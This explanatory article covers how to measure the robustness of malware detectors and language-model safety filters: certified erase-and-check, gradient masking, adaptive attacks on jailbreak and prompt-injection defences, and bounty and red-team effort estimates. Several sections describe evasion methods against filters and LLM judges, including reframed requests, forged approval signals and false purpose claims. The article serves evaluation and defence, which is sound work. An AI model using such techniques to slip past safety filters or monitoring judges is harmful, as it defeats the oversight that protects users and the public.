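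The erase-and-check procedure first runs the filter on the whole prompt. It then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure flags the prompt. When an attacker has added at most d tokens at the end, one of these versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, the procedure always flags the attacked version, whatever tokens were added.

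The procedure's recall is therefore at least as high as the filter's clean recall, whatever ending of up to d tokens an attacker adds, and a tester can measure this lower bound without any adversarial prompts. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. Another, based on DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test set. By the rule of three, the DistilBERT filter's true recall on such requests is above 97.5% with 95% confidence.

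When the same DistilBERT filter ran without erase-and-check, a gradient-guided attack reduced its recall from 100% to zero by adding 12 tokens.

Each shortened version of a prompt gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. For example, a filter might flag the harmless question "How do I kill a process in Linux?" once its last few words are gone. If each version had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 21 checks would produce a false alarm on 19% of harmless prompts. The actual rates were far lower, at about 3% for Llama 2 and 2% for DistilBERT, partly because Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. But they used ChatGPT to write the harmless prompts, and real users may write more borderline ones.

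The procedure needs much more computation if the attacker can add tokens anywhere in the prompt instead of only at the end. Covering six tokens at the end takes seven checks, while covering six scattered anywhere in a 20-token prompt would take about 60,000. With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt for scattered tokens rose from 0.01 seconds without erasing to 4.59 seconds for four tokens and 28.11 seconds for six.

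Kumar and colleagues also tried faster variants. One checked a random 30% of the shortened versions and still caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in their test, but that figure is adversarial recall against one attack and carries no guarantee. The full procedure's certificate covers only added tokens, up to a limit, so it doesn't apply if an attacker rewords the request or adds even one token too many.

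### What official texts require

European and US official texts treat robustness as separate from accuracy. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. A separate paragraph requires protection against attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err, so a clean recall figure would not meet it. The article sets no minimum for recall with or without an attack, and many spam and malware filters probably fall outside the high-risk category. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so providers need to check which date applies to their kind of system. According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which is voluntary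 guidance in the United States, a system optimised for accuracy alone tends to be less robust to attack, and one optimised for robustness may be less accurate.

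## How far can a measured adversarial recall be trusted?

Few detectors come with a robustness certificate, so most evidence of robustness comes from attacks that someone has tried. Recall measured under an attack is only an upper limit on worst-case recall (24% for the invented detector), because alterations that were not tried might lower it further.

The upper limit on adversarial recall tends to fall over time, because later attacks can add to the known evasions but can't remove any. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack shows that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

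### Why a failed attack proves little

According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake. For example, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that many attack programs, including versions in the four most-used Python libraries, returned the last altered input they tried, even if it had failed and an earlier one had succeeded. A tester who relied on such a program would have counted some successful evasions as failed attacks.

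Other causes are harder to spot. Suppose a neural network computes a score s for each file and flags the file if s is above zero. A standard gradient attack follows the slope of the model's loss. For a malicious file, that slope is proportional to 1/(1 + eˢ), which is about 0.007 at s = 5. If the developers multiply every score by 100, this factor becomes about 10⁻²¹⁷, which the arithmetic in most neural networks rounds to zero. Every verdict stays the same, so worst-case recall does too, but the attack no longer has a slope to follow.

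*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published image classifier whose gradient was zero almost everywhere. A standard attack achieved little against it, but dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses, to avoid such failures without manual tuning. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all but two models, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

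An attack may also stop too soon. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to double the number of steps and check that the success rate doesn't rise. On small photographs, a gradient attack with full access to the classifier usually needs no more than 100 to 1,000 steps, but they mention a case that took a million.

### Gradient masking

The rescaled scores are an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't guide an attack towards errors that it could cause. This can happen by accident, but Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes it unavoidable, and describe three causes. Some defences include a step without a usable gradient, such as rounding. Some make random choices, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Others chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely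 large.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine had reported robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the developers had set for attacks. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defended image classifiers and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and one still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

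Athalye and colleagues also list results that suggest masking:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random changes find errors that a gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some items.

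In the first four cases, the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one, so a worse result suggests that its search was poor. The fourth check requires testing at several budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that testing at one fixed budget can make a failed attack look like real robustness.

The fifth check suits images better than malware. An attacker with no limit on changes can turn any photograph plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on the result. A malicious file has to stay malicious however much the attacker changes it, so a detector that uses a cue the attacker can't remove may withstand unlimited padding.

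Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing the defence and attacking what is left. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is blocking it. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list of checks may not cover every case, so a model that passes all these checks may still be masking its gradients.

### Defences that later attacks overturned

Developers responded to such failures by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they studied, most of which turned out to add no robustness.

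Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had used. A common mistake among developers was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen, so the researchers conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A standard set such as AutoAttack can therefore expose a weak defence, but a good score against it may only mean that breaking the defence requires a different attack.

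Thirteen failures out of thirteen do not imply that every defence fails, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they did not drop any that withstood their attacks.

The same pattern has reappeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The defences' developers had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attacks with little computing power, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

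Four of the 12 defences are detectors that screen text for attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. An attack had to evade the detector to succeed, so recall on the final attacks was below 10% for the first three and at most 29% for PIGuard. For two defences that rely on the wording or layout of the model's instructions, attack success rates rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones.

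Automated attacks can miss weaknesses too. On a selection of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 participants, so the difference may be due as much to the number of attempts as to human ingenuity.

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They accept that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks.

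*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences against prompt injection. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence averaged a 21.7% success rate, while the most successful adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

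Some of the gap between the fixed and adaptive attacks may come from the choice of test cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Running the adaptive attacks on all of them would have cost too much, so they used only 40, drawn from cases where the model was vulnerable. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would show how much of the gap comes from adapting the attack.

An attack that worked against one model is a weak test of another, partly because it is suited to the first. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed attacks that had succeeded against one of three language models. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model, but in only 11.8% against the other two.

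### Several attacks on the same items

Several attacks can do more damage together than separately if they succeed on different files. Suppose a detector catches every unaltered malicious file, and each of three attacks gets 30% of the files past it. An attacker who tries all three on every file lowers recall to 70% if they succeed on the same files, and to 10% if no two succeed on the same file.

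| Overlap between the three attacks | Recall under each attack | Recall with the worst result for each file |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed on the same 30% of files | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Success of one attack is unrelated to success of the others | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Each succeeds on a different 30% | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The three separate results are identical in every row, so a report that gives only those results leaves the combined recall anywhere from 0.10 to 0.70. The tester has to record the outcome for each file to narrow that range. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice recall under the strongest single attack is often close to the combined recall. That is most likely when one attack is much better than the rest.

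The results for RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, show how much aggregation can matter. Six adaptive attacks on it succeeded 2.92% of the time on average with one language model and 3.75% with the other. If each attack ran on 40 cases, these averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts per model. If every success came on a different case, an attacker who tried all six attacks would succeed on 17.5% of the cases with the first model and 22.5% with the second.

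Combining attacks also adds effort. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker found alone, but they used three times as many attempts. A combined figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the total effort.

Even when recall counts the worst result for each item, it depends on which items are in the test. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* deliberately looked for fragile items. It gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones likely to lie near a decision boundary, and put an image classifier through adversarial training. A small change then made the classifier switch from the wrong label it had learned to the right one on 91.10% of these planted images, whereas an ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on 36.82%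 of ordinary images. The planted images are artificial, so 91.10% doesn't predict what would happen to real inputs, but it shows how much more vulnerable the easiest targets can be than the average.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Both are estimates of an underlying quantity. Comparing two such rates makes sense if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures its own accurately. A doctor would not judge two treatments by comparing two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other. Most of the paper's examples concern jailbreaks, but the reasoning also applies to detectors.

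In one example, an earlier study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak and 0.31 for a rival. It counted a request as successful for its own jailbreak if any of 392 replies was harmful, but allowed the rival only one reply. A language model's replies vary, so even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a model 50 times each without any jailbreak, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreaks in a previous study had reached 0.88 on the same model with about 50 tries, although the two studies did not judge success in quite the same way.

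Most malware detectors always give the same verdict on the same file, so only a new variant counts as a new attempt. If one detector is tested on 10 variants of each file and another on 1,000, their recall figures measure different things.

Measured adversarial recall depends on both how many attempts attackers get and what feedback they can learn from. In Jain and colleagues' tests, attackers succeeded against the three models in at most 1% of cases on the first attempt and in 7.9% to 16.8% of cases within 15 attempts. The rate was still rising when the tests ended. In a separate comparison, where all attackers had 15 attempts, those who could see their earlier attempts and the model's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, while those without that feedback never succeeded.

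Success rates can also mislead because the tester has misjudged the outcomes. Let α be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the tester recognises, and F the share of failures that the tester mistakes for successes. The measured rate will be, on average,

Tα + F(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 0.50 and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The rates differ because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Its true positive rate T and false positive rate F are 0.90 and 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. A tester who has measured T and F can recover the true rate as (measured rate − F)/(T − F), which gives 0.50 for both.

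When measuring a malware detector's adversarial recall, it matters whether each altered file still does damage. If nobody checks, an attack that breaks more files than another will look stronger than it is.

Test items can also be mislabelled. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published test set. Complying with one of them would clearly have broken the relevant usage policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A model that answered the two harmless requests would still have been marked as unsafe. Similarly, a harmless program mislabelled as malware lowers a detector's measured recall when the detector correctly lets it through.

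### One malware detector under two attacks

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found that an attack that always worked and one that rarely did could give opposite impressions of the same detector. The detector, AdvDA, adapts to changes in Windows malware. It turns each file into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. Each month for five months, Li and colleagues retrained it on files from March to May 2024 plus 500 newly labelled ones, then tested it on malware from the following month.

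The first attack had full access to the model and slightly changed each pixel value of the image, but it didn't produce a program that matched the altered image. The second had access only to the detector's score and rewrote the program itself without changing what the program did. Against the undefended detector, the first attack succeeded every time and the second succeeded 12.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained eight hardened versions, six on images with altered pixels and two on rewritten programs. The table shows the undefended detector and four of the hardened versions. Success rates are averages over the five months and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

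| Altered samples used in training | Success of pixel changes up to 8/255 | Success of rewritten programs | Clean recall | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Pixel changes up to 2/255, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Rewritten programs, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
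| Rewritten programs, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Training against one attack did not reliably protect against the other. Pixel changes still defeated both versions trained on rewritten programs every time. Rewritten programs evaded the six versions trained on pixel changes 10.2% to 15.0% of the time, about as often as they had evaded the original. The rate for the original varied from month to month with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so these small differences mean little.

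The protection did not extend even to a stronger version of the same attack. Against the model trained on pixel changes of up to 2/255, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time at that limit and 75.9% of the time at 8/255. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the threat as well as the model.

Training on rewritten versions of only the new files cut the attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% with almost no loss of clean recall. Adding rewritten versions of the old files lowered the success rate to 3.2%, but the detector then missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware and took 77 times as long to train as the original.

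An attack success rate normally counts only files that the detector caught before the attack, and each of the nine versions caught different files, so their rates were hard to compare fairly. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only the malware that all nine versions detected, which left between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the false positive rate. These are probably among the easiest files to detect, because even the weakest version caught them.

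The success rates therefore can't be converted directly into recall on all malware. If they held for every detected file, recall on rewritten programs would be about 61% for the original detector (0.703 × 0.871), 66% for the version trained on rewritten new files and 30% for the version with the lowest success rate. True recall is probably lower in each case, since files a detector barely catches should be easier to get past it.

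The 12.9% could reflect either a robust detector or a poor search. The attack can work, since it succeeded more than 90% of the time when Li and colleagues ran it against the raw-byte detector MalConv. They suggest that AdvDA's image network smooths out the small, scattered changes that rewriting produces, so the score gives the attack little guidance. That could mean that few evading versions exist, or that they exist but this attack can't find them, much as gradient masking hides errors from a gradient attack.

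The 100% figure has the opposite weakness. It shows that the detector misclassifies some image close to that of every file tested, but not that any working program produces those images. For real malware, the two results establish that rewriting can defeat the undefended detector on at least 12.9% of these files. An attack that used some other signal might succeed on many more.

### What a report has to state

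*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) sets a good example. It applies one search procedure to every model, calls the worst result found the "evaluation worst case", and limits its claims to that result. Readers need to know how the tester obtained such a result to interpret it. The table draws mainly on recommendations by Carlini and colleagues and by Chouldechova and colleagues.

| What to state | What readers can't judge without it |
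|---|---|
| The detector's version, its threshold and the false positive rate on unaltered items | Whether extra false alarms explain a high recall |
| Clean recall on the same items | How much of the loss the attack caused |
| What the attacker wants, knows and may change | Which attackers the figure covers |
| The attacks, their settings and how the tester adapted them to this detector | Whether a weak or borrowed attack explains a good result |
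| Attempts per item and the feedback after each one | Whether the figure is comparable with another |
| How the tester confirmed that altered items were still harmful | Whether the evasions were genuine |
| The number of items, how the tester chose them and how the results were combined | Whether the figure is an average or the worst result for each item, and how precise it is |
| Results at several budgets and with longer searches | Whether the attack stopped too soon |

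Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item on it. They also ask developers to release their code and trained models so that others can attack them. Releasing them matters because few researchers retest published defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that retested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A company may be unwilling to publish a detector it relies on, but it could give outside testers access.

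For the invented detector, an adequate summary might read: "At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless files, the detector caught 990 of 1,000 randomly chosen malicious files. We then used full knowledge of the model to attack those 990 with three methods adapted to this detector. Each method could add up to 10 kilobytes to a file and make up to 1,000 queries. We ran every altered file to confirm that it still did damage. The detector caught 240 of the original 1,000 files, or 24% (95% confidence interval 21% to 27%), counting a file as caught only if all three methods failed to evade detection. Doubling the number of queries did not change this result. A better attack might lower the figure."

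## What changes for safety filters on language models?

A safety filter is a classifier that screens what people send to a language model, what the model writes back, or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two that the AI company Anthropic built. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and stops it if it turns harmful.

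A tester can run an altered malware file to see whether it still does damage, but people can disagree about how much an attacker may change a request written in plain language and whether the altered request is still harmful.

### A clean test

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports a typical clean result for a filter that screens Chinese prompts about law and compliance. The filter caught 363 of 369 violating prompts, a recall of 98.37%, and wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless ones (0.42%). Many of the harmless prompts contained alarming words, for example in questions about whether an act is a crime. The same model had wrongly flagged 36% of them before Chen trained it for this task. Some of the violations were disguised attacks, but they came from a fixed collection, and Chen did not search for prompts that would evade this filter.

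The filter did much worse on prompts from another source, even without an attacker. On 2,100 questions adapted from a general safety test, its accuracy was 56.81%, and a version with broader training data reached 65.05%. A filter that flagged nothing would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the questions were harmless. The published counts imply that the two versions caught only 24% and 34% of the unsafe questions. Chen had to convert multiple-choice questions into safe and unsafe prompts, so some labels may not suit a filter.

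### The same attacks on eight systems

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight systems on the same items and applies the same decision rules to their answers. Five are general-purpose language models acting as judges: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM, a Chinese model. Two, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, are smaller classifiers built for filtering. The eighth, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text, for questions the developer sets in advance.

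The researchers tested 50 attack variants with 100 items per condition. Some variants gave the judge direct commands, while others disguised the wording, made false claims about the text's purpose or forged signs that an earlier check had approved the text. Most had little effect on the main task, flagging harmful requests. Direct commands and simple excuses got at most 6% of flagged requests past any system.

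The strongest attack reframed the request so that complying seemed harmless. The table shows its effect on the six systems in this task. The last column assumes that if a system missed the original request, it also misses the reframed version.

| System | False positive rate, no attack | Clean recall | Attack success rate | Implied recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 27% | 79% | 9% | 72% |
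| GPT-6 Astra | 15% | 79% | 56% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 81% | 54% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 12% | 88% | 25% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9% | 81% | 28% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 89% | 15% | 76% |

Li and colleagues call Jev the most robust system on this task because it had the lowest attack success rate. But GLM-5.1 flagged about as many of the altered requests with fewer than half as many false alarms. The researchers suggest that Jev's strictness explains both its resistance and its false alarms. They did not adjust the systems to a common false positive rate, which would have shown how much of Jev's resistance remains when the systems are equally strict.

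Some of the lost recall may not be error. The reframed message asked only for a general explanation, and an honest answer to that might do little harm. In a follow-up test, this softer request accounted for the whole effect on the language-model judges. The study did not record how the assistant would have replied, so it is unclear whether the altered requests were still harmful and the judges were wrong to pass them.

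The ranking changed on phishing emails. Before any attack, Jev caught 62% of them and the GLM judges caught 77% to 81%, all with almost no false alarms. Forged approvals had got no harmful requests past Jev, but the strongest version got through 29% of the phishing emails Jev had flagged, lowering its recall to about 44%. The same attack cut GPT-6 Astra's recall from 64% to about 43%, while the GLM judges missed 8% to 11% of the emails they had flagged. Llama Guard 3's recall fell the most, from 52% to about 20%, when a false statement about the email's purpose was added. The same statement had no effect on Jev and made Prompt Guard 2 flag more hidden instructions in another task.

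An attacker can also try to raise the false positive rate. When the researchers added a reassuring sentence to harmless requests, the share that the GLM judges flagged rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. An attacker could use this to overwhelm the people who review flagged messages.

Language-model judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same input. When the researchers sent the same requests again without changes, 4.8% to 8.6% of these judges' verdicts changed, compared with 1% of Jev's. A measured attack success rate of 5% may therefore reflect chance alone, and an attacker may get a request through by sending it again.

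The test setup can also distort results. In the first run of a translation attack, the translation model silently refused 43% of the requests. The attack seemed to work far better on the language-model judges (23% to 38%) than on Jev (8%), but the gap disappeared once the researchers translated every request.

### No agreed limit and no agreed label

Research on images could define an attack simply, as a change that stays within a set limit at each pixel. Such a small change doesn't alter the picture's correct label, so a program can check whether the classifier got it wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models lack such a definition, which makes progress much harder to measure.

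Researchers limit how much an image attack can change the pixels because the right answer depends on the picture. Replacing a cat with a dog would change the right answer, so it would not be an interesting attack. A language model should never give dangerous help, whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. But they have no standard for what counts as a real attack. For example, asking a model to repeat harmful text the user supplied produces a harmful output but reveals no meaningful weakness.

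Someone also has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and researchers often leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several problems with that. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. A judge can also be vulnerable to attack. And a filter that resembles the judge may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same things. Using non-experts as judges doesn't solve the problem, since they can't reliably tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

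A disguise that gets an answer past a filter can also make the answer less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two such disguises to ordinary science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A success rate that ignores this loss of accuracy overstates the danger, though the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

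The third difficulty is finding the strongest attacks. On images, an automated attack follows the gradient and finds worse cases than people do. Text consists of separate words, so an attack can't change a prompt in small, smooth steps, and "harmful" has no formula to optimise. Rando and colleagues conclude that human experts often produce the best attacks. The human competitors in *The Attacker Moves Second* also outperformed its automated search.

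These objections apply less to a filter than to the model behind it, because a filter's verdict is yes or no, and its developer can set the false positive rate and use its gradients. A filter can also come with guarantees if its developer assumes a limit on the attack, as erase-and-check does for added tokens, but an attacker can ignore that limit. A clear definition has not solved the problem for images, and Rando and colleagues point out that even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved.

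### The injury classifier

If an attacker can write any prompt, some prompt probably gets past every current filter. Worst-case recall is then close to zero for all of them, so testers can't use it to compare them. They can still measure how hard it is to find a failure for each filter.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, did this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their system had to continue a story without describing an injury to any character. A language model generated continuations, and a classifier blocked any that it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury.

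The researchers trained a baseline classifier on ordinary story excerpts. They then paid contractors to write excerpts describing injuries that the classifier would miss, and retrained it on those excerpts. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

The baseline and the final classifier each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a random set of 100,033, a recall of 99.92% at a false positive rate of about 25%. That many false alarms would be unacceptable in most products, but this system could propose another continuation when the classifier rejected one.

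The baseline classifier had about one miss per 50,000 random excerpts, but a contractor trying to cause a miss needed only 13 minutes with the tool and 20 without it. Adversarial training roughly doubled these times, to 26 and 44 minutes for the final classifier, without changing the result on clean data.

The team soon regretted the positive tone of its original announcement, according to Ziegler's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). It had hoped for a classifier that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. After publication, a team member using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage with a graphic death that the classifier did not flag.

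Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, because the team had told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the excerpt injurious. Many contractors also reused the same simple tactics. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise signs of these attacks, which would make successful attacks take longer to find without making the classifier more robust to other kinds of attack.

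### Hours, queries and dollars

Developers now report how much effort attackers spent searching for ways past filters in use. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. No participant got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

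The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with this filter and 14% without it. That test used a prepared set of attacks, so it can't replace the human search.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, count successes per query. They record a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

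| Filter | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| The same approach with a cheaper first stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version, which also uses the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

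The counts are too small to rank the newer designs. Even if the production version were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 independent queries would reveal at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in their questions and payments, which the researchers changed along the way.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Readers can learn little about the safeguards from this figure without knowing how many jailbreaks the search found. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier periods and ran new automated searches. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cyberattack jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Such retests check only whether known weaknesses remain.

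Outside testers have estimated what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports none below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 each, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which features FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. The test combined mostly public jailbreaks into about 1,500 attacks. Gleave said it was deliberately not the hardest test possible, so a skilled attacker who adapts to each refusal may need less than $14,000.

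The UK AI Security Institute measures how long experts take to break a model's safeguards. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had broken every leading system it tested, taking 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, and UKTN (2025) likewise reports a roughly 40-fold improvement. In May 2026, the institute's experts needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

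### What search effort measures

Search effort estimates how much work an attacker must do to find a failure, which recall on a fixed test set does not measure. It doesn't require a limit on how much the attacker may change the input, and it revealed a difference between Redwood's classifiers that clean recall could not. But the result depends on the searchers as well as the filter.

Whether people find a filter's failures depends heavily on their skill. In Anthropic's bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak that produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions against the filter whose first stage uses less compute. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Searchers also look for the failures that earn them money. Redwood's contractors had no reason to describe a graphic death, because a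 hint of an injury counted just as much.

Better tools shorten the search even when the filter stays the same. Redwood's tool cut the time by about a third for the baseline classifier and by two fifths for the final one, so a figure of seven hours from 2025 may be out of date once attackers have better automated help. The filter's speed also affects the time. Li and colleagues ran the same automated search against Jev in about 200 seconds and against GPT-6 Astra in about 1,600, mainly because Jev answers faster. The longer time doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is better protected. The search succeeded on 11 of 50 requests against it and 5 of 50 against Jev, a difference that could be chance.

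Two reported search times may not measure the same thing. Redwood divided the total time spent by the number of successes, so its figure of 26 minutes includes time spent on failed attempts. The tester who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production filter took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. When nobody succeeds, the total time is only a rough lower limit on the effort required, and it applies only to those testers.

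The effort of finding a universal jailbreak also falls mainly on the first person to find it. Until the developer fixes the weakness, anyone who gets a copy can use it within minutes. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, addresses them and tests again. The harm a jailbreak does in the meantime depends on how soon the developer hears of it, and a search for jailbreaks before release cannot measure that delay.
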